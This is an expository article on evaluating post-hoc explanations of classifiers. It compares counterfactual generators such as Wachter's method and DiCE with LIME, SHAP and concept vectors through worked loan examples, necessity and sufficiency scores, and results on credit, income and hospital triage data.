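# Benchmarking counterfactual explanations of classifiers against other post-hoc explanations

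## What counterfactual and other post-hoc explanations are, and how they are scored

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a loan application, a restaurant review or a photograph, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. During training, an algorithm adjusts the function's parameters so that its labels match the known labels of past examples as closely as possible. The trained classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and the border between two regions is called a decision boundary. For loan applications, the boundary separates applicants who get the loan from those the bank refuses. With two input features and a simple scoring rule, the boundary can be drawn as a line. A neural network's boundary can't be drawn, and the network's parameters do little to explain it. Even the small network that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained on three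 facts about law students, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had 941 weights.

A post-hoc explanation describes a trained model's behaviour without changing the model. A counterfactual explanation is a version of an input that has been changed, usually as little as possible, so that the model classifies it differently. A feature attribution scores each input feature's importance to a prediction. A concept-based explanation estimates how a human-readable property, such as service quality in a review, affects the output. Other methods retrieve similar examples.

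### One refused loan, explained four ways

Suppose a bank gives applicants 2 points for each £1,000 of annual income, subtracts 3 points for each £1,000 of debt, and lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. An applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000 scores 60 − 30 = 30, so the bank refuses the loan.

A counterfactual for this applicant is a person with the same debt and an income of £45,000, who would score exactly 60 and get the loan. Wachter and colleagues use the same two incomes to illustrate their proposal. Clearing the whole debt would also bring the score to 60, so this applicant has more than one counterfactual.

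An attribution needs a reference point. If the average applicant earns £40,000 and owes £4,000, the average score is 68. Relative to that average, this applicant's income lowers the score by 20 points and their debt lowers it by 18, for a total drop from 68 to 30.

A concept-based explanation could use financial strain, which a loan officer would recognise even though no field on the form records it. If people under strain typically earn £5,000 less and owe £5,000 more than otherwise similar applicants, strain lowers the score by 25 points.

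The bank could also point to a past case, such as another refused applicant with an income of £31,000 and a debt of £9,000, or the nearest successful applicant, with an income of £36,000 and a debt of £4,000. Related methods trace the training examples that most influenced a prediction. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) calls this instance attribution.

### How a generator finds counterfactuals

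A counterfactual generator is an algorithm or model that produces counterfactual inputs. Training a classifier means holding the data fixed and adjusting the weights; Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. For an input $x$, a model $f$ and a desired output $y'$, they solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x').$$

The squared term is the prediction loss, which is large when the model's output is far from the target $y'$. The second term is the distance between the original input and the changed input $x'$. In practice, one solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$.

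Much depends on the distance. Their suggested default is

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k},$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of its ordinary spread that a few extreme values hardly disturb. Say the deviation is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt. Raising income by £15,000 then costs 1.5 units and clearing the debt costs 2.5, so the minimum puts the whole change on income. If the distance squared each term instead, the minimum would spread the change over both features, with about £11,030 more income and £2,650 less debt. The absolute-value form tends to leave most features alone, which makes the result easier to communicate.

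The law-school network shows that a poorly chosen distance can produce unrealistic counterfactuals. The researchers searched for changes that would give five students an average predicted grade. With a squared distance that ignored the features' different ranges, the search returned prior grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6 for students whose real averages lay between 2.4 and 3.7. Dividing each term by the feature's spread kept the proposed averages between 2.6 and 3.5. For Black students, the counterfactuals also changed race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

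A single counterfactual may also be useless to its recipient, who perhaps cannot earn £15,000 more but could pay off a debt. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore built DiCE, a generator that searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$ at once. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{yloss}\big(f(c_i),y\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i}\mathrm{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{dist}(c_i,c_j)}.$$

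The first two terms are again prediction loss and distance. The prediction loss falls to zero once the output is safely past the threshold, so pushing an applicant's income to an extreme does not reduce it further. The new term is the determinant, which for two counterfactuals at distance $d$ from each other equals $1-1/(1+d)^2$. This is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and about 0.94 at a distance of 3. Moving two near-duplicates apart therefore lowers the loss much more than moving two already different proposals further apart.

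Another way to get several counterfactuals is to repeat a single-counterfactual search from random starting points. When Mothilal and colleagues requested ten counterfactuals this way on COMPAS, a dataset about bail decisions, most were duplicates or failed to change the label. Nearly 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on all four of their datasets, though they lay further from the original input. Later work still uses the determinant. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) includes $1-\det(K)$ in its loss, and *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) optimises the same measure of diversity and uses DiCE as a comparison.

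### How attribution and concept methods work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simple linear model. LIME represents the input as a list of parts, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. It makes many random variants with some parts missing, runs the classifier $f$ on each, and gives more weight to variants that resemble the original. It then fits a linear model $g$ that uses at most a chosen number of parts and minimises $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z'))^2$, where $z'$ lists the parts present in variant $z$ and $\pi_x(z)$ is the variant's weight. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. If the classifier is sharply non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will fit well. LIME can still show that a classifier relies on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label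 in the training data but is not a proper reason for it. For a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy, LIME gave weight to "Posting", a word from the message headers that appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

SHAP rests on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the score of feature $i$ as

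$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f_{S\cup\{i\}}-f_S\big],$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $f_S$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, and the fraction weights each subset so that the sum is an average over every order in which the features could become known. For a linear model with independent features, the order does not matter and the score is the feature's weight times its difference from the mean, as with the −20 and −18 above. It does matter for a lender who accepts only people with both a steady job and a clean credit record. If half of all applicants have each, independently, the average output is 0.25. For an applicant with both, learning of the job first adds 0.25 and learning of the record then adds 0.5; in the reverse order the two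 numbers change places. Each feature therefore gets 0.375, and the scores add up from 0.25 to 1. The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, so practical versions estimate the average. Kernel SHAP does so with LIME's kind of regression and a different set of weights.

On images, each pixel is a feature. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes a saliency map that shows the magnitude of the class score's derivative with respect to each pixel, which measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in that pixel. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network. The map highlights regions but doesn't show whether a region matters for its colour, texture or shape.

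Concept vectors deal with such properties directly. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) collect pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and random pictures, then record one network layer's activations on both. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the concept's vector. The derivative of the class score along this vector measures how sensitive the prediction is to stripes. The concept score for a class is the share of its images for which this derivative is positive. Because even random pictures yield a vector, they repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose concept scores do not differ reliably from one half.

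### Scores for counterfactuals

Validity is the share of proposed counterfactuals that the model classifies as intended. Mothilal and colleagues count only distinct counterfactuals, because otherwise a generator could score 100% by repeating a single valid one.

Proximity measures how close a counterfactual is to the original input. In one version, the score for continuous features is the negative of the average scaled distance, so higher is better. Categorical features count only as changed or unchanged, so a new degree counts the same as a new occupation.

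Sparsity measures how few features a counterfactual changes, and papers report it in opposite directions. For a counterfactual that changes two of eight features, the formula of Mothilal and colleagues gives 0.75, where higher is better. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) reports the fraction of features changed, 0.25, where lower is better.

None of these measures rules out absurd inputs, such as an applicant who has gained a degree and grown younger. The problem is worse for image classifiers. As Wachter and colleagues observe, the smallest change that flips an image's label is an adversarial perturbation, which people can barely see and which seems to move the picture just outside the space of real images. Such a counterfactual would score very well on validity and proximity, but the viewer would learn almost nothing from it. Counterfactuals are therefore also scored on plausibility,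 which is how realistic the changed input is. Furman and colleagues estimate it by fitting a statistical model of the data and computing how probable the counterfactual is under that model.

### Scores for attributions

An attribution contains no new input whose label one could check. The usual procedure is to edit the original input according to the ranking. In a deletion test, the evaluator removes the features that the explanation ranks highest and measures the change in output. In a retention test, the evaluator keeps only those features. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, write the two as

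$$\text{deletion}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{retention}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j,$$

where $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ and $r$ is the set of top-ranked words. Suppose a classifier calls a film review positive with probability 0.9. Without the top words the probability falls to 0.3, and with those words alone it is 0.85. The deletion score is 0.6 and the retention score 0.05, both good, because a high deletion score and a low retention score are desirable. For methods that score every word, the benchmark averages the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

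DeYoung and colleagues call the deletion score comprehensiveness and the retention score sufficiency. The term "sufficiency" can mislead, because in work on tabular data it also means how well holding a feature fixed preserves the prediction while the other features vary.

*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a known weakness of deletion with two sentences that differ only in their last word, "good" in one and "bad" in the other. The classifier labels them positive and negative, and an explanation correctly picks the last word of each. Deleting those words makes the sentences identical, and they get the same label. For one of them this is the original label, so the test counts a correct explanation as a failure. A text with words deleted may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may be a poor guide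 to its normal behaviour.

Attributions are also scored for plausibility, but the word has a different meaning there. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a position paper on language processing, uses plausibility to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness to mean how accurately it reflects what the model does. Plausibility is usually measured by how closely an explanation agrees with the reasons people give. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues found that attention weights, numbers inside the network that some researchers read as importance, matched human-marked passages better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect). But LIME's words had the higher deletion score, 0.187 against 0.129 for attention, while random words scored 0.058.

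An explanation method can score well on both faithfulness and plausibility. Lu and Ma measured plausibility against word rankings by GPT-4, a language model, instead of an expert's. GPT-4's rankings correlated with those of one human researcher at 0.71 to 0.86. Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP estimates, and LIME were generally the strongest methods on deletion and retention, which test faithfulness. On two of the three tasks, their top four words also overlapped with GPT-4's by more than 60%, though the full rankings agreed only weakly. This is modest evidence, because the standard of plausibility was itself a model's output.

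An unrealistic counterfactual is normally a defect, but an attribution that no sensible person would give can be the most valuable result if the model really relies on the highlighted feature, as with the header word in the newsgroup posts.

### Putting unlike explanations on one scale

For the refused applicant, the counterfactual is an input, (£45,000, £10,000), and the attribution is a vector of scores, (−20, −18). Validity is undefined for the vector, and the counterfactual doesn't provide the feature ranking that a deletion test needs. The attribution explains why the applicant scored 30 rather than the average of 68, whereas the counterfactual shows a change that would raise the score from 30 to the threshold of 60. Income has the attribution score that is larger in magnitude, −20, but raising this applicant's income to the average would bring the total only to 50 points, and the bank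 would still refuse.

Researchers work around this by converting one form of explanation into the other, comparing both with a known effect on the model, or giving both to people and testing what they learn.

Attributions can be converted into counterfactuals, and counterfactuals into attributions. Ge and colleagues edit only the features that an attribution selects until the label changes, then divide validity by the average size of the edit. An attribution therefore scores well if small edits to its features flip many predictions. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) derives feature scores from sets of counterfactuals. It also uses counterfactuals to test attributions for sufficiency and for necessity, which is how often changing a feature alone changes the prediction. A third kind of conversion turns both explanations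 into small classifiers. In the paper that introduced DiCE, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan gave each new point the label of its nearest neighbour among the original input and at most ten counterfactuals. On random points around the input, this rule matched the original classifier about as well as LIME's linear model, which had used 5,000 samples. The rule is meant to approximate a person reasoning from examples, but the comparison doesn't test whether people reason that way. Conversion also loses information, since a feature score derived from counterfactuals no longer includes the value a feature would need to reach, such as the £45,000.

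Comparing explanations with a known effect avoids favouring either form. The evaluator makes a controlled change, records how the model's output changes, and checks how closely each explanation predicted the result. For concepts, this check can use restaurant reviews that people have rewritten to alter only one aspect of the meal. Alternatively, the evaluator can choose a model whose workings are visible. Ge and colleagues used logistic regression and treated its coefficients as the correct answer. Their counterfactual score agreed with the coefficients at least as well as the established tests did. This is reassuring, but logistic regression is so simple that the result may not carry over to a deep network.

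Tests with people show whether an explanation is useful. Ribeiro and colleagues found that non-experts with LIME explanations could pick which of two classifiers would generalise better. Kim and colleagues built image data for which they roughly knew how much the network relied on a concept. Their concept scores closely matched this reliance, but saliency maps failed to convey it to human viewers. However, users performing well is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the classifier's reasons. In a stricter task, people predict the model's output from the input and the explanation alone.

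Jacovi and Goldberg found no consistent formal definition of "faithful" in the literature and argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan regard counterfactuals as always truthful because the model itself supplies the new label, but this guarantees only the label of one point. Comparisons of counterfactuals with other explanations have used "faithful" in at least four senses: agreement with deletion effects, agreement with causal concept effects, fit to the distribution that the model has learned, and consistency of a model's self-explanation with its own behaviour.

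## LIME and SHAP tested with counterfactuals on credit and income data

An attribution ranks features but doesn't show whether changing the top one would alter the decision, or whether its value settles the decision regardless of the rest. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma used counterfactuals to check both. To test the first, they let a generator change only a feature that LIME or SHAP ranks highly, and counted how often it could flip the prediction. For the second, they froze that feature and let the generator change all the others.

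### Actual causes and but-for causes

Lawyers call A a but-for cause of B if B would not have happened but for A. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) starts from this idea and notes that it is too narrow to define causation, because A can cause B without being a but-for cause. For a classifier, a feature's value is a but-for cause of the prediction if changing that value alone changes the prediction.

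Mothilal and Tan illustrate the gap with a model of three yes-or-no features that outputs 1 when $0.4x_1+0.1x_2+0.1x_3\geq 0.5$. At the input (1, 1, 1) the sum is 0.6. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers it to 0.2 and flips the output, so $x_1=1$ is a but-for cause. Setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers the sum only to 0.5, so the output stays 1. But $x_2$ still matters, because the output would depend on $x_2$ if $x_3$ were 0.

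The broader notion of an actual cause, taken from Joseph Halpern's work on causality, covers such cases. A feature value $x_j=a$ is an actual cause of the output $y^*$ if the input has that value, the model outputs $y^*$, and other features can be set so that the model still outputs $y^*$ with $x_j=a$ but gives a different output with some other value of $x_j$. If $x_j$ stands for a group of features, no smaller part of the group may meet the same conditions. A but-for cause is the special case in which the other features can keep their original values. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) tightens the general definition but proves that but-for causes count as causes under all three of its versions. The measurements on credit and income data use only but-for causes, so they don't depend on which version is right.

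A but-for cause need not guarantee the output. With $x_1=1$ and the other two features at 0, the sum is 0.4 and the output is 0. A value is sufficient only if the output stays the same whatever the other features do, and no single feature of this small model passes. Since few features of a realistic model are always necessary or always sufficient, Mothilal and Tan measure how often they are. For an input with value $a$ for feature $j$, values $b$ for the rest and output $y^*=f(a,b)$, the two quantities are

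$$\text{necessity}_j=\Pr\big(f(a',b)\neq y^*\big),\qquad \text{sufficiency}_j=\Pr\big(f(a,b')=y^*\big),$$

where $a'$ is a random replacement for $a$, and $b'$ a random replacement for $b$. Both depend on which replacements one allows.

### A model with two features

A second model from the same work is simple enough that everything can be calculated exactly. It outputs 1 when $0.45x_1+0.1x_2\geq 0.5$. Both features are uniform on [0, 1], and the input to explain is (1, 1), where the weighted sum is 0.55.

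With $x_2$ at 1, the output stays 1 only if $x_1$ is at least 0.889, so a random replacement for $x_1$ flips it in about 89% of draws. With $x_1$ at 1, the output stays 1 if $x_2$ is at least 0.5, so a random replacement for $x_2$ flips it in 50% of draws. The second rate is higher than one might expect from the coefficients alone (0.45 and 0.1), because the prediction clears its threshold by only 0.05, and halving $x_2$ uses up that margin.

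Holding $x_1$ at 1 while $x_2$ varies preserves the output in 50% of draws, and holding $x_2$ at 1 while $x_1$ varies preserves it in about 11%. A random point in the square gets the output 1 one time in 36, or about 3%. A high $x_1$ makes a positive output far more likely and a high $x_2$ makes it a little more likely, but neither guarantees it. The sufficiency of $x_1$ is exactly one minus the necessity of $x_2$, but only when there are two features, because holding one fixed is then the same as changing only the other.

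| Score at (1, 1) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Shapley value, uniform background | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Shapley value, median background | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Shapley value, all-zero baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Share of DiCE counterfactuals that change the feature | 0.975 | 0.967 |
| Share of Wachter counterfactuals that change the feature | 1.00 | 0.975 |

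SHAP estimates Shapley values, which divide the difference between the average and actual outputs among the features. Against the uniform background, learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output from 0.03 to 0.50, a gain of 0.47. Learning it after $x_2$ raises the output from 0.11 to 1, a gain of 0.89. The average gain is 0.68, and the same calculation for $x_2$ gives 0.29, so $x_1$ accounts for about 70% of the rise above the average output.

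The gain of 0.89 is also the necessity of $x_1$, and the gain of 0.47 is its sufficiency minus the average output. Mothilal and Tan associate counterfactuals with necessity and both LIME and SHAP with sufficiency, but SHAP values depend on both properties. With two features, a Shapley value gives the two gains equal weight. With 20 independent features, each gain would get a weight of 1/20, and the remaining weight would go to cases in which some but not all of the other features are known.

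The choice of background matters just as much. With an all-zero background, the sum reaches 0.45 with $x_1$ alone and 0.1 with $x_2$ alone, so the output turns positive only when both are present, and each gets a score of 0.5. These scores correctly describe the change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), but they don't show how much more $x_1$ contributes to the sum. With the median (0.5, 0.5) as background, $x_1=1$ brings the sum to exactly 0.5, the threshold, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. If the median of $x_2$ were 0.49, the sum would fall just short and each would get 0.5 again. In their experiments on real data, Mothilal and Tan used a median background because a large one made SHAP slow. They acknowledge that this may have limited SHAP's strength.

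### How restricted generation estimates the two scores

Real classifiers have too many possible inputs for exact calculation, so the researchers use counterfactual searches. They request $n$ counterfactuals for each of $N$ test inputs and calculate

$$\text{necessity}_j=\frac{V_{\text{only }j}}{nN},\qquad \text{sufficiency}_j=\frac{V_{\text{all}}-V_{\text{all but }j}}{nN}.$$

Each $V$ is the number of distinct valid counterfactuals that the generator finds when it may change only feature $j$, all features, or all features except $j$. Suppose it tries to find four counterfactuals for each of 200 people, 800 in total. If it finds 240 by changing income alone, income has a necessity of 30%. If it finds 800 with every feature free and 720 with income frozen, income has a sufficiency of 10%. The subtraction keeps failures that occur even with every feature free from counting toward income's sufficiency.

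A search success rate mostly measures whether any changes flip the prediction, whereas the probability it replaces measures how common such changes are. In the two-feature model, a competent generator that may change only $x_2$ will always find a value below 0.5. Asked for one counterfactual, it gives $x_2$ a necessity of 100%, where the exact value is 50%. If $x_1$ is frozen, the generator lowers $x_2$, and if $x_2$ is frozen, it lowers $x_1$, so both features get a sufficiency of zero when the exact values are 50% and 11%. InterpretML's guide to the DiCE software, *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE*, describes the same strict standard, under which a feature is sufficient when the generator finds no counterfactuals without changing it.

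### What the credit and income data showed

Mothilal and Tan trained classifiers on three datasets. Those trained on Adult-Income, which has eight features from the 1994 US census, predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Those trained on LendingClub, which has eight features of loans made between 2007 and 2011, predict whether the borrower repaid. Those trained on German-Credit, which has 20 features, predict whether a person is a good credit risk. For 200 random test inputs from each dataset, they ranked the features with LIME and with SHAP, then generated one, two, four, six or eight counterfactuals with DiCE and with Wachter's single-counterfactual method, which they restarted from random points.

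In German-Credit, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three together gave a necessity of almost 100%. The pattern was the same but weaker in Adult-Income.

This comparison is lopsided because it sets one feature against 17 in German-Credit and against five in the other two datasets. A lender might use 20 yes-or-no criteria of nearly equal weight and accept anyone who meets at least 15. For an applicant who meets all 20, no single criterion has any necessity, but a generator free to change 17 of them will always succeed. Even a perfect ranking of the criteria would get the same poor result. The researchers also let the generator change all of the top three features. Necessity rose but stayed below 100% whenever they requested more than one counterfactual. This still sets three features against 17. A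 fairer control would be three features chosen at random from the lower ranks.

The low necessity in German-Credit mainly reflects the classifier, whose decisions rarely depend on one feature alone. Changing the feature that LIME or SHAP ranks as most important may therefore not be enough to change the outcome, but this doesn't show that either method ranks the features in the wrong order. Higher-ranked features generally had higher necessity, except for LIME's second-ranked feature in Adult-Income, which was usually education.

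LendingClub has one dominant feature, a seven-level loan grade that the company assigns as an indicator of repayment. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of borrowers and SHAP for 73%. When the researchers requested one counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature almost always produced one, but the feature's necessity fell quickly as they requested more. Part of that fall occurs because a feature has a limited number of values. The grade has only six alternative levels, so it can produce at most six of eight distinct counterfactuals, which caps its necessity at 75%. For a yes-or-no feature, the cap is one of eight, or 12.5%. This limit doesn't apply when only one counterfactual is requested, so it can't alone explain the low necessity in German-Credit.

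Sufficiency was close to zero in Adult-Income and German-Credit. With any one of the top three features frozen, DiCE still found nearly all of the counterfactuals requested, up to eight per person. In LendingClub, freezing the top feature made the search harder, but its sufficiency with DiCE stayed below 20%. The test is strict, so near-zero scores are expected for any classifier in which several features can compensate for each other. The scores show that a top-ranked feature doesn't fix the prediction by itself, but LIME and SHAP rankings don't imply that it does.

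The generator also affects the score. In LendingClub, with the same classifier, the Wachter method gave the top features higher sufficiency than DiCE did when more than one counterfactual was requested. With the top feature frozen, the Wachter method, which lacks DiCE's diversity term, often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals, and the formula counted those failures as sufficiency.

The loan grade raises a different problem, because the company bases it on several factors, including the borrower's credit score, but the test changes only the grade. This is a legitimate way to probe the classifier, which does give an output for such an input, but it can mislead about borrowers, because a better grade rarely comes without a better credit history. In the two-feature model, if $x_2$ were a copy of $x_1$, changing $x_1$ would also change $x_2$ and flip the output in 91% of draws, while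 changing $x_2$ alone would still flip it in 50%. Mothilal and Tan assume that features are independent and leave these dependencies for later work. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021) defines necessity and sufficiency scores that account for them, but computing them requires a causal diagram of how the features influence each other, which is unavailable for many datasets.

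### Importance scores from how often a feature changes

Counterfactuals can also be used to rank features. Mothilal and Tan score each feature by the fraction of counterfactuals that change its value. If three of four counterfactuals for the refused applicant raise income and one reduces debt, income gets 0.75 and debt 0.25. The scores are then averaged over requests for different numbers of counterfactuals, and averaged again over many inputs to give a global score.

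InterpretML's *Estimating local and global feature importance scores using DiCE* interprets this frequency as a measure of necessity. That interpretation calls for caution, because in the two-feature model DiCE changed $x_1$ in 97.5% of its counterfactuals and $x_2$ in 96.7%, although their necessities are 0.89 and 0.50. The score counts any change, however small. For example, the counterfactual (0.88, 0.99) adds equally to both features' scores, although the drop in $x_1$ accounts for almost all of the label change, since (0.88, 1) would also have flipped the output. *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) instead weights each changed feature by its effect on the prediction score.

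On the real data, agreement between methods depended on the dataset. The average LIME and SHAP scores were strongly correlated in Adult-Income and LendingClub. In LendingClub, the two counterfactual scores also agreed with them, since every method gave weight to the loan grade. In German-Credit, the correlation of the DiCE scores with LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 for every number of counterfactuals, and it could turn negative as the number grew. In 98% of the test cases, the two features that DiCE changed most were the number of existing credits at the bank and the number of people the applicant must support, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th. The Wachter method most often changed the credit amount, which LIME ranked 16th.

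The researchers attribute this to the 20 features, which offer many different ways to cross the decision boundary, and to DiCE's diversity term, which rewards using them. Two observations support this explanation. In Adult-Income, agreement with LIME and SHAP fell as the number of counterfactuals rose. In German-Credit, scores from the Wachter method, which has no diversity term, correlated moderately with LIME and SHAP, and more closely with them than with DiCE. Changing DiCE's diversity weight between 0.25 and 1 barely changed the scores, which correlated above 0.96 with each other, but none of those settings switched diversity off.

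The counting rule may add to the disagreement. The three German-Credit features that rose so far up the ranking are all quantities, which a generator can change slightly without adding much distance, and the rule counts even a slight change as a full one. *FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) lets the user set how large a change must be before it counts. On a set of 4,269 loan applications, the credit score changed in 76% of counterfactuals and the next feature, the loan term, in only 20%. SHAP's top three features were the same as the counterfactuals' and in the same order, so here too the methods agreed when one feature dominated. Raising the threshold showed that the credit score often changed only modestly.

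The sample of counterfactuals behind each score is also small and selective. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in German-Credit, so a set of eight depends on the generator as well as the classifier's boundary. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares ten generators on one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset and finds that switching between them can bring every feature into the explanation. A low correlation between DiCE and SHAP therefore can't show which of the two is wrong. Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no ground truth to settle such cases, because each method highlights a different property of the decision function.

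### The hospital triage case

Mothilal and Tan's last dataset shows how much the choice of explanation method can matter to someone judging a model. Hong, Haimovich and Taylor collected the data from three emergency departments for *Predicting hospital admission at emergency department triage using machine learning* (2018). The classifier, a neural network with two hidden layers, uses 222 features to predict whether a patient will be admitted. The features are 13 triage measurements, nine demographic facts such as race, gender and insurance, and 200 yes-or-no entries for patients' complaints on arrival.

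Averaged by group, DiCE scores ranked the triage measurements highest, LIME scores the complaints, and SHAP scores the demographic features. An auditor who saw only the LIME scores might conclude that the network relies mainly on medical complaints and is fair. With the DiCE and SHAP scores, the auditor would have reason to ask about race and insurance. Hong and colleagues had built a smaller model from the most informative variables, which included five of the nine demographic features but only eight of the 200 complaints. This is some evidence that the network relies on demographic features too, though the smaller model was of a different type and may work differently.

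LIME and SHAP agreed closely on eight features, but their correlation was almost zero on 222. SHAP gave most complaints a score near zero, and the median background probably explains much of this. If fewer than half of all patients report chest pain, the median entry is 0, so a patient without chest pain matches the background and SHAP gives that feature a score of zero. Sampling error may also contribute, since *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) found that sampling-based importance weights become less accurate as the number of features grows. The near-zero correlation is thus partly due to how the researchers ran the methods, not only to how the methods define importance.

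The necessity test gave a more direct reason to doubt LIME's ranking of features. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about 26% of patients, the third-ranked feature was the Emergency Severity Index, a nurse's rating of how urgent the case is. This test compares single features, so the objection about comparing 17 features with one doesn't apply.

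Sufficiency was again near zero, but DiCE often failed to generate the eight counterfactuals requested per patient. It found only 68% of those requested, whether or not a top feature was frozen, and a complete set for just 53 of the 200 patients.

### Whether the test favours counterfactuals

A necessity score measures how often a generator can flip the prediction, and a DiCE importance score measures how often the generator changes each feature when it does so. DiCE would therefore have an advantage in any comparison that used necessity as the standard. Mothilal and Tan don't call either kind of explanation better and recommend using both, but their results leave open how far the low scores of LIME and SHAP depend on the test.

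Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability*, measured necessity and sufficiency without DiCE's search, which they argued is too slow and too often unsuccessful on sparse data with many features. Their data covered more than 200 drilled oil and gas prospects, each with 35 attributes. To measure necessity, they varied one feature in fine steps and recorded the share of steps that flipped the prediction. To measure sufficiency, they copied a feature's value from a case with the desired output into cases with the other output and recorded the share that switched. On the two-feature model, evenly spaced steps would give the exact necessities of 89% and 50%. Copying would give sufficiencies of about 49% and 9%, close to the exact values, whereas DiCE's search gave zeros. On the drilling data, some features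 that LIME or SHAP ranked higher still had lower necessity or sufficiency than features ranked below them, so the mismatch doesn't come only from DiCE's search, although this method also treats features as independent.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, reversed the test and judged the DiCE importance scores by deletion and retention, replacing features with their average values. On a diabetes dataset and a heart disease dataset, the DiCE scores came last on both tests, behind LIME and SHAP. Most of the gaps were within the margin of error, but LIME's lead on the heart data was clear. The researchers acknowledge that replacing features with averages can bias the test. Their own method also starts from DiCE's output, but it compares the values a feature takes in successful counterfactuals with its values in failed attempts. A feature scores highly when the two distributions barely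 overlap. This method came first on the diabetes data and matched LIME on the heart data. Counterfactuals can evidently produce a ranking that does well on an attribution test, and the DiCE scores probably did poorly because they count how often a feature changes but ignore how far it moves.

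## Attribution methods and counterfactuals judged by each other's tests

A SHAP score depends on the background data that SHAP compares the input with. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) used this dependence in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* to design attributions for people who want to overturn a decision. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, compares a refused applicant with similar applicants whom the model accepts.

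### SHAP with counterfactuals as the background

The background for SHAP is usually a sample of the training set. Some users take only examples with the opposite label, or only those with the opposite predicted outcome. Each of these backgrounds stays the same for every input, so SHAP may compare a customer who has a new account and no mortgage with long-standing customers who own their homes. Counterfactual SHAP uses the 100 training examples nearest to the input among those that the model classifies differently. Since these are real cases, the background contains no absurd combinations of features.

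The refused loan applicant, who earned £30,000 and owed £10,000, had scores of −20 for income and −18 for debt relative to the average applicant. If the background is instead the nearest successful applicant, who earns £36,000 and owes £4,000, income accounts for 2 × 6 = 12 points and debt for 3 × 6 = 18, so debt becomes the more important feature. Both attributions describe the bank's rule correctly. Income matters less in the second because the applicant's income is closer to the successful applicant's than to the average.

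A SHAP score also lacks a direction. Two people can have the same large score for a feature even though one needs to raise the feature's value and the other to lower it. Counterfactual SHAP therefore adds a trend for each feature, which is $+1$ if the feature's average among the counterfactuals is higher than the input's value and $-1$ if it is lower. For the applicant above, the trend is $+1$ for income and $-1$ for debt.

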